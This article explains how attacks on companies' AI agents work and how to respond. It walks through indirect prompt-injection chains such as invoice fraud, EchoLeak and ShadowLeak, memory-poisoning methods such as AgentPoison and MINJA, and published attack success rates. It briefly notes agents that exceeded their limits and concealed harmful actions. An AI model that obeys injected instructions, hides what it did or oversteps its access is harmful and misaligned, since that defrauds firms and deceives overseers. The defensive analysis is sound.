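# Security incidents involving AI agents in companies: how the attacks work, how likely they are by 2031, and how to respond

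## How a company's AI agent works and what counts as a security incident

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search internal files and process invoices. An agent may send an email or change a record before anyone sees its mistake, whereas a person still has to decide what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer. A security failure in an agent can therefore directly affect a company's money and data, and responders have to reconstruct the series of actions the agent took.

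The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This definition covers both a coding assistant on one engineer's laptop and layers of agents that hand each other work. Incidents matter most when they involve production agents, which are in live use on a firm's real data and systems.

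### The agent loop

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agent systems, divides an agent's work into four repeated steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop stops when the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, usually called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls that the model writes and feeds back the results. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. The context is all the text the model has as input when it generates its next action.

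Take an invented company, a wholesaler with a few hundred suppliers, which has handed its accounts-payable work to an agent. A supplier of cardboard packaging mails an invoice for €8,400. One run might go like this:

1. The harness starts a task and builds the context. It puts in the wholesaler's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the stored details of this supplier and the text of the mail.
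2. The model writes a request to look up the invoice in the accounting system. The harness executes the lookup and adds the result, which includes the original purchase order, to the context.
3. The model processes the whole context again, now longer by one result, and requests a search of the wholesaler's contracts for this supplier's payment terms. A paragraph comes back: thirty days.
4. Amount and terms agree, so the model writes a message to a second agent, whose job is to prepare payments in the bank's portal. The message gives the supplier, the amount, the account number and the due date.
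5. The second agent adds the payment to the afternoon's batch, which a clerk releases. The first agent stores a note about the invoice and stops.

Each choice in that run depended on text that earlier steps had brought in. A bad event in an ordinary AI system may come down to one input and one output, but with an agent it unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. The trajectory log records all of this, and a firm that keeps only the final output loses most of the evidence.

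### Memory, documents, connectors and credentials

An agent normally loses the context of a task when the task ends. Memory is what it stores and later recalls. The wholesaler's agent stores each supplier's contacts, usual bank account and habits (for example, that one supplier always sends a corrected invoice a day later), so it doesn't have to work everything out again each morning. But a false entry also stays in memory after the email that caused it is gone, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward long after it has lost the original source.

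Dehghantanha describes the usual method of retrieving text from a document store. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for stored passages with similar numbers, and adds the closest ones to the context. It selects passages by similarity alone unless the firm builds checks on authorship and permission into the search. A poorly configured retriever can therefore bring up documents that the person asking has no right to see, or a page that an outsider managed to get into the store.

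Connectors are the software that links an agent to a tool or data source, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this purpose. The wholesaler's first agent has connectors to the supplier mailbox, the accounting system and the contract store, but not to the bank. Only the payment agent can reach the bank's portal. This separates duties only in part, because the payment agent prepares what the first agent tells it to. The clerk who set up the process, the two agents and the bank's portal form a delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which a task and the authority to do it pass.

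An agent acts on other systems with passwords, tokens or a service account, and those systems check the credential but not the reason for the request. If the accounts-payable agent changes a supplier's bank details, the accounting system records a valid change by an authorised account, even if a stranger's email prompted it. The common standards for managing logins do not help much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their designers assumed predictable applications and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine identity, and an agent that mixes several people's text and passes work to other agents does not fit those assumptions well.

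### Why instructions and data mix

An agent is harder to secure because its model has no dependable way to keep the company's instructions separate from the material it works on.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens so far. Write *s* for the wholesaler's standing instructions, *m* for the supplier's mail and *r* for the tool results. What the model computes is

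P(next token | *s*, *m*, *r*),

with *s*, *m* and *r* joined into one sequence. The expression has no separate slot for commands and no field for who wrote which part. A sentence in *m* that reads like an order can shift the probabilities in the same way as a sentence in *s*.

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it, and the model may treat the line as an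 instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads while working, and the agent follows them.

Developers try to separate instructions from outside text by training models to give the operator's instructions precedence, wrapping outside text in markers, and running detectors over incoming content. These measures make attacks harder, but a marker is only more tokens in the same sequence, and a new phrasing may get around the training that teaches the model to act on it. Judging from how the models work, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, though this is not proven. Dehghantanha takes a similar position, that operators must design for a model that may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

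Software outside the model can enforce a firmer boundary. The Frontier Model Forum points to CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. An interpreter then runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces rules on its use. With this design, an email from a supplier should not be able to add a step to the program. The email could still contain a false account number, which the program would process like any other unless someone had written a rule about account numbers.

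Security engineers have an older name for the resulting weakness, the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a component with higher privileges into acting for them. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and concludes that a firm should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a simple remedy from a public exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is awkward for the wholesaler, which bought its accounts-payable agent so that mail from outsiders would lead to payments. Suppliers have no right to prepare payments or edit the ledger, so the agent would lose those powers whenever it opened their mail and would be of little use.

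### Flaws, demonstrations, attacks and accidents

Writing on agent security often runs together four things that a firm has to keep apart.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. If the wholesaler's agent accepts new bank details from any email that appears to come from a known supplier, that is a vulnerability even if nobody ever sends a forged email. Many flaws in commercial software receive a public identifier called a CVE number, and flaws in products that contain AI agents now receive them too.

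Researchers usually demonstrate a flaw on a test system or with the owner's permission. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible but gives little idea of how often criminals attempt it.

An attack on a live system requires someone who intends to do harm or gain access. Pustozerova and colleagues take their definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which defines an attack as an *attempt* to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to use it without authorisation. Failed attempts therefore count as attacks, so the wholesaler may be attacked by email every week without suffering any harm.

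Finally, an agent can do harm when nobody has attacked it. For example, if the packaging supplier sends a reminder under a new reference number, the agent may mistake it for a second invoice, and the wholesaler pays twice. Pustozerova and colleagues mention more dramatic recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

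Two public catalogues offer some help in sorting the evidence. OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of web-application flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list covers leading risks in agent systems, from hijacked goals to "rogue agents". The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies.

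The OWASP list is the broader of the two because it includes failures without an attacker. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say the risks are not theoretical, but they name a case for only six of the ten and do not say which cases were demonstrations and which were live events. The four risks without a named case include spoofed messages between agents and cascading failures.

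ATLAS has a field for this distinction. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the whole catalogue by this grade. The practice is worth copying, but the grade records the best evidence for a technique, not how common it is, so a technique used in one real incident gets the same grade as one used in a thousand.

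Pustozerova and colleagues find many academic papers on attacks against AI but relatively few documented real-world incidents. They say attackers still prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen credentials, though the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this subject.

### What counts as an incident

Existing definitions of an incident differ in what they cover. In American federal law, an incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or of the systems that hold it, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or a security policy. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses this definition alongside the wider term "adverse event", which means any event with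 negative consequences, regardless of cause. The federal definition may not cover the double payment, because the agent had full authority to prepare payments and may have broken no policy, even though the money is gone. The OECD's definition of an AI incident does cover it, because it requires only that harm occurred in an event involving an AI system. But it also covers biased outputs, physical injury and much else that a security team would not handle.

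A company that wants to plan for agent failures needs a definition in between, with a threshold that excludes trivial events. A workable one defines an operationally consequential incident as an agent-related event that forces a firm to interrupt a process, restore or disclose data, notify outsiders or bear a material cost. This definition has a narrow and a broad version.

- **Narrow:** the event meets the threshold and an attacker was involved, that is, a person inside or outside the firm who deliberately set out to misuse the agent or the systems around it.
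- **Broad:** the event meets the threshold, whatever the cause.

Every incident that counts in the narrow version also counts in the broad one. If a forged email leads the wholesaler's agents to prepare a payment to a thief's account, and the clerk spots and deletes it, the firm has had an attack and a near miss but no consequential incident. If the firm then suspends the agent for two days to check every other payment, the event counts in both versions, although no money left the bank. The double payment counts only in the broad version, and only if recovering the money costs enough to matter. Each firm has to set that threshold as a sum of money before anything happens, because people are tempted to choose a figure afterwards that keeps the event from counting.

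Both definitions are worth keeping. A security team that wants to know whether its defences against attackers work should count incidents under the narrow one. The broad one is more useful for staffing and budgets, partly because nobody may know in the first hours which kind of event it is. The wholesaler, for example, sees a payment to the wrong account before it knows why the money went there.

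Incident response follows a lifecycle that long predates AI agents. Revision 3 of NIST Special Publication 800-61, by Nelson and colleagues, organises it into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself, which includes containment (stopping further harm), eradication (removing the cause) and recovery (returning systems to trusted use). Organisations apply lessons from each function to the others as soon as they learn them. The previous revision, from 2012, treated response as an occasional job that a separate team usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Many organisations write their procedures down as playbooks, which list the steps for people to follow in a particular type of incident.

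## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads becomes an action

An attacker doesn't need a password to misuse a company's agent if the agent will read something the attacker has written. In an indirect prompt injection, that text leads the agent to act for the attacker with the company's credentials. OWASP links the technique to six of the ten risks on its list for agentic AI, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

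### From a document to an action

Suppose a thief wants the money that the wholesaler owes its cardboard supplier. The attack takes five steps, and a defender could stop it at any of them.

1. The thief gets text into something the agent will read. Here it is an invoice mailed in the supplier's name, with a passage for the agent that a person would overlook. On other agents the passage could sit in a calendar invitation, a product review or a comment in a code repository.
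2. The harness brings the text into the context. With mail this happens as soon as the agent starts on the message. A document in a store has to wait until someone's query resembles it closely enough for the retriever to pick it.
3. The model accepts the passage as an instruction. The passage claims that the supplier has changed banks, and asks the agent to use the new account and leave the change out of its summary.
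4. The model writes a tool call and the harness executes it. In this case the call is a message to the payment agent, with the thief's account number in the usual field.
5. The harm leaves the agent. The payment joins the afternoon's batch. If the thief had wanted data, this step would be an outgoing mail or a web request with the data inside it.

The third step is easier for the attacker when the request resembles the agent's normal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 test scenarios built on this principle. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a hostile marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. This is an ordinary action for a mail assistant, but it causes the user to miss the deadline. The researchers sorted the attacks they collected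 into 27 strategies, and the most successful was imitating the model's own earlier reasoning. This works because the model receives its own reasoning and the attacker's email in the same sequence of text.

Ordinary software can still stop the attack at the fourth step. Dehghantanha recommends that operators treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before running it. His example is a coding assistant with a command-line tool. A user asks it to set up a popular open-source project, and the project's introductory file contains an instruction to download and run a malicious program. The assistant runs the command unless something checks it first.

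Users often don't notice any of this because they tend to look only at the agent's final answer. The injected text may also end up in the agent's memory or in a message to another agent, in which case the attack continues after the task ends.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from the mail and files they can open. Researchers at Aim Security found it and had a working attack chain by January 2025. Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text causes the model to use internal data that the outsider has no right to see.

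In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the chain from public material, without repeating the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal request to a human colleague, and Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions not to mention the email and to write the most sensitive details in its context into a web address in its answer.

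Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen. Three things happened there:

- Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A link only leaks data when someone clicks it. The attacker therefore had Copilot write the address of an image, which the employee's program loads by itself.
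- A content security policy, which lists the domains that a page may load material from, should have blocked the image. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and this service carried the request to the attacker's server.

The attack crossed several trust boundaries. An email from a stranger entered the same context as confidential files and steered an assistant that could read whatever the employee could. The assistant's answer triggered a network request, which a trusted Microsoft service sent outside the company. Commentators call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click anything, but the employee does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email.

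Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format used in the attack from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts. These changes close the routes this attack used, but they don't prevent the model from following an instruction in an email.

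Microsoft, which runs the service, reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated vulnerability, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their paper's subtitle. Customers would have found it hard to check Microsoft's report, because an affected employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email made the agent find sensitive mail and visit an attacker's web address with the data attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and office computers might hold no trace of it. The people who found the flaw reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.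 Here too, no evidence emerged of a campaign against real victims.

### How often injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues got their data from a competition held in late 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

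Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess. However, in nearly all scenarios an attempt counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. The rates therefore understate how often agents took harmful actions, such as paying a thief, that hurt a firm even if the agent reports them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

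Those models are now old, but Gray Swan has kept the competition going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. Model developers use attacks from these rounds as a benchmark. Anthropic did so in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and added tests with an attacker that learns from its failed attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. A separate benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), covers a wider mix of models, including older and smaller ones, without added defences.

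| Test | Attacks | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 1,130 attacks that worked on several models | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | – |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
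| Opus 5, browser use | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | none |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 1,810 selected attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| *INFUSE*: mixed models | 40 tasks | 15.4% to 19.6% of runs | – |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, which has it reason at length before acting. *INFUSE* has two figures because a language model classified 19.6% of the runs as compromised, while a fixed set of checks found 15.4%.

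Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of attacks, so the table doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Even the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's. Each company also tested its own product, although the attacks came from outside.

OpenAI's internal results look much better than the external one. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23% for Sol. But OpenAI also trains its models against that attacker, so a good score partly shows that they learned to resist it in particular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* stresses that Sol's 3.77% failure rate is the share of attempts that succeeded in test environments, not the chance of a breach in production.

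The zero in the browser row, from 129 scenarios, is also uncertain. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample of such situations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the usual 95% bound, three divided by the number of trials). A zero can also depend on the attacker. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In Anthropic's July tests, its successor Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of coding attempts. Whether the newer model was weaker in this respect or the attacks had become stronger, the earlier zero was a poor guide to the later failure rate.

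Many companies don't run the strongest model on routine work. In Anthropic's comparison, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6 failed within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time, so a firm that sorts its mail with a cheap model may be closer to the *INFUSE* average than to the figures for Opus 5. *INFUSE* also found that attacks make agents less useful, so even an attack that misses its goal may disrupt the work. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, completed 77.5% of tasks without injections in its material and 62.6% with them.

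### Why a low rate can still matter

An agent may read thousands of outside documents a day. If each hostile document succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success among *n* hostile documents is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.5%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 39% for 100 hostile documents and about 99% for 1,000. Here, *n* includes only hostile documents, which are a small part of most firms' mail.

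Anthropic's computer-use test gives good reason to doubt that attempts are independent. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 (0.54%). If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all 15 successes fell in one scenario, where the rate was 7.5%.

A firm usually can't tell from a published average how vulnerable its own agents are. Suppose 14 firms have agents resembling the 14 scenarios, and each firm receives 100 hostile documents. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, each firm would have a 42% chance of at least one successful attack. If the failures cluster as they did in the test, one firm would almost certainly suffer a successful attack and the other 13 would be fairly safe, so the average chance would be only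 about 7%. The 13 would still face some risk, because 200 failed attempts don't prove that the next one will fail.

Another problem with putting 0.5% into the formula is that most attempts in a competition are part of a search, in which people try a wording, watch it fail and change it. A criminal would search first and then send only the text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The repeat test included 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and these succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%, depending on the model. For documents of this kind, *p* is closer to one half than to 0.5%, so an attacker who sends a handful is likely to succeed at least once.

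Anthropic argues that real attackers face a harder task than its test attacker, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and because repeated attempts raise the risk of discovery. This is a fair point about the wholesaler's agent, which has its own instructions and tools. It applies less to an assistant that thousands of companies buy in much the same form. An attacker can buy the same assistant and test attacks on it without the targets noticing, and a text that works may then work at many companies at once.

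### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if some injections get through, a firm can limit the damage. Simon Willison (2025), who writes about AI security, describes EchoLeak as another case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A single injected passage can make an agent with all three send private data to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes a case that also combined all three, in which a malicious issue (a bug report posted on the software platform GitHub) made an agent with a GitHub connector leak data from private code repositories.

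Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this kind of theft, however convincing the injected text is. Which one is easiest to remove depends on the agent's job. A research agent that browses the web can often do without confidential files. The wholesaler's agent has to read suppliers' mail, and it needs the contracts to check payment terms. Blocking its outgoing mail would be easier, if a person can send its replies.

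The rule has two gaps. First, data may leave through a channel nobody planned. In EchoLeak, the assistant had no tool for sending mail, but the data left through an image. Second, an injection can cause harm inside the firm without sending anything out, for example by changing a supplier's account number in the ledger or deleting a folder.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security summarises it, allows an agent to work without human approval if it has no more than two of the trifecta's three properties. An agent with all three needs a person to supervise it. This lets a firm keep a useful agent that Willison's warning alone might lead it to give up, but employees have to spend time on approvals and the work waits for them. A cautious firm would count the power to change records or move money in the same way as the power to send data out.

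The rule also depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. The wholesaler already has a clerk who releases each batch of payments, but that may not be enough. If the clerk sees only a familiar supplier and the expected amount, the thief's payment goes through. The approval request has to show what is unusual, in this case that the account number differs from the stored one. Checking the agent's full log instead is rarely practical. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

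### Keeping instructions and data apart

Some defences try to stop injected text from steering the agent at all. They differ in how firmly they separate that text from the company's instructions.

The mildest approach is to mark outside text. Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, is one of the measures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking takes little effort and lets the agent use everything it reads, but it only makes the agent less likely to follow instructions in the marked text. Reddy and Gujral expect that marking would have kept Copilot from following the email, but would not have stopped the automatic image request if the model had followed it anyway. They expect that strict rules on what the employee's program may load would have stopped that request. They based these expectations on the published account and did not test them.

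A stronger approach keeps outside text out of the context. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. EchoLeak would then fail by default, since a stranger's email would not appear beside internal project files. But the assistant would also miss relevant mail. A salesperson who asks about the state of a contract would get an answer without the customer's latest message, unless she remembered to ask for outside mail. Once she does, the stranger's email and its instructions are back in the context. The default also doesn't stop a hostile document that is already in an internal store.

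Information-flow control goes further by using software outside the model to label each piece of data by origin, keep the labels attached as the agent works, and block any action that breaks a rule about them. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so clever wording doesn't defeat it. Microsoft's FIDES uses this method, and PYMNTS describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection. CaMeL works similarly.

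The wholesaler could use such a rule for bank details, under which an account number from an email may not enter a payment unless it matches the stored record. The attack at the start of this section would then fail even if the model treated the invoice as genuine. When a supplier did change banks, the agent would stop and a clerk would have to telephone. This would add little work, because suppliers seldom change banks. Staff would have to step in much more often for an agent whose whole job is to act on requests from strangers, such as one that books appointments, because nearly every useful action would depend on outside text. The rules also can't catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice that bills for 500 boxes when only 400 arrived.

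Anthropic's browser product uses a looser arrangement called auto mode. One detector inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. This combination produced the zero in the table. It restricts the agent only slightly, but both layers are statistical, so a new kind of attack may get past them.

### Whether the flaw is permanent

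According to Help Net Security, OWASP regards the mixing of instructions and data as an architectural flaw. The competition results support this view. Every model failed at least some of the time, and a family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models from different developers. Dziemian and colleagues think this suggests a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, and they call for defences in the system around the model.

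Training has nevertheless greatly lowered the rates. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser, both without added safeguards. On OpenAI's selection of Gray Swan attacks, the rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor. General progress in ability probably doesn't explain this. Among the competition's models, scores on a hard science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues credit the training recipe. Resistance doesn't always carry over from one kind of work to another. Claude Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. With auto mode on, its browser failures fell to zero, so system design can protect a vulnerable model, at least against the attacks in that test.

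The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Opus 5's zero rate of successful injections alongside OpenAI's December 2025 admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The two are compatible because the architecture means nobody can promise that an injection will fail, while training and safeguards affect how often one succeeds. A firm can use the measured rates to choose a model, but it still needs to limit the agent's permissions.

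It is harder to predict whether attacks will become so laborious that criminals turn to something easier. In the 2025 competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, even against the most resistant models. But those models lacked the detectors and classifiers that commercial products now add. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Gray Swan's three-week public bug bounty, which targets production agent harnesses. The bounty's results should be better evidence of what persistent attackers can achieve against the systems companies buy.

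## Memory poisoning: how a false record changes later decisions

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later recalls. For example, checking account numbers against the stored record doesn't help the wholesaler if a thief has already changed that record.

### From write to payment

The attack has two phases. During the write, hostile content enters the agent's memory or a document store, often through an indirect prompt injection. During the recall, a later task brings that content back into the context, and it changes a decision. Weeks can pass in between. At the wholesaler, the attack might go like this:

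- 3 March: A thief writes in the cardboard supplier's name that the supplier has changed banks, and that its invoices will show the old account number for a while. The mail asks for no payment. The agent stores a note with the new number and closes the task.
- 14 April: The real supplier sends an invoice for €8,400. The harness adds the supplier's stored details to the context, including the note. The agent passes the thief's account number to the payment agent, with a due date of 14 May.
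- 14 May: The clerk sees a familiar supplier, the expected amount and an account number that matches the agent's stored record, and releases the payment.
- 2 June: The supplier asks where its money is.

The trajectory log for 14 April contains a genuine invoice, a genuine purchase order and a note from the agent's memory. Nothing in that run came directly from the thief. The email that led to the note arrived 91 days before the complaint, so a firm that keeps its logs for 90 days would have deleted that evidence the day before the complaint. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) points out that in some incidents the agent's logs never recorded the change, because the attacker edited a stored document without going through the agent.

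The thief succeeds only if the agent stores the false record, recalls it in the right task and acts on it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(recalled | stored) × P(used | recalled).

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately for six models. They put hostile text into documents that a user asks an assistant to process. Some of the planted memories concerned actions, such as where to send exported files. GPT-5.5 stored these in 91.5% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. But once such a memory was in the context of a related task, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 79%. Sonnet resisted the attack mostly by not storing the memories, so a false record that gets into its memory by another route is still dangerous.

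### What an agent stores, and who can write to it

Conversation memory stores past exchanges almost word for word, including the emails and tool results the agent processed. Anyone whose text the agent reads can therefore put content into that memory.

With summarised memory, a model condenses each session into facts or short notes. Outsiders can still plant text in it, but only text that survives the condensing. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mem0, a system that extracts facts, kept some version of the planted text in 61% of test runs, while four other systems kept it in 98% or 99%. Attackers can also tailor their text to the filter. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed for memories that store only selected facts, with success rates of up to 95%. Condensing can also make a lie more credible. "A mail claims that the supplier has a new account"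 may become "the supplier has a new account", with no sign for later tasks that the claim came from a stranger.

A retrieval store holds documents that the agent searches by similarity. Employees with permission to add or edit files can write to it, and so can outsiders whose documents the firm adds automatically. If the store includes public web pages, almost anyone may be able to write to it.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark is also called *MemPoison*, found that agents gave the attacker's answer more often when a false memory came from another agent or a tool result than when a user had typed it. This is a problem for companies because agents often receive mail and web pages as tool results.

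### How much access the attacker needs

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the main experiments, gave the attacker the most access. It assumed an attacker who can add records directly to the store and inspect the model that converts text into numbers for the similarity search. The attacker also has to get a trigger phrase into the victim's query. The researchers searched for phrases that give any query containing them numbers far from those of normal queries. The planted records contain the same phrase, so a query with the trigger retrieves them, while other queries rarely do.

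AgentPoison planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 records. On average, 81.2% of queries containing the trigger retrieved only planted records, and 62.6% led to the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. Accuracy on normal queries fell by less than one percentage point. Success in such large stores is less alarming than it sounds, because the trigger keeps legitimate records from competing with the planted ones. A thief who can only email the wholesaler can't add records directly or choose the words of the agent's later searches, though an insider might be able to do both.

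*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can poison an agent's memory without direct access to it. The attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks normal questions about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent answers with B's data and stores the question and its reasoning as an example. The attacker then asks more questions, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. The agent keeps making the swap because it retrieves its own earlier mistakes as examples. In the end, memory holds an innocent-looking question with the wrong reasoning, which the agent can retrieve when a doctor asks about patient A.

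Dong and colleagues tried this on agents for health records, online shopping and exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored in memory, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries went wrong. But the health-records agent started with only four records in memory and the others with none, although 30 to 50 unrelated queries from other users arrived during the attack.

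The attacker in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) has no account and can only send emails or calendar invitations. In one example, similar to the wholesaler's case, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and the user's next message to the colleague goes to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, with a simulated working week already in memory. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

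### Memories that already hold legitimate records

A production agent may have months of records, and the legitimate ones can keep a false one from being retrieved. If the retriever returns the *k* closest records, a false record gets into the context only when fewer than *k* legitimate records match the query better.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent that retrieved three records per query. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and zero. It rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records per query.

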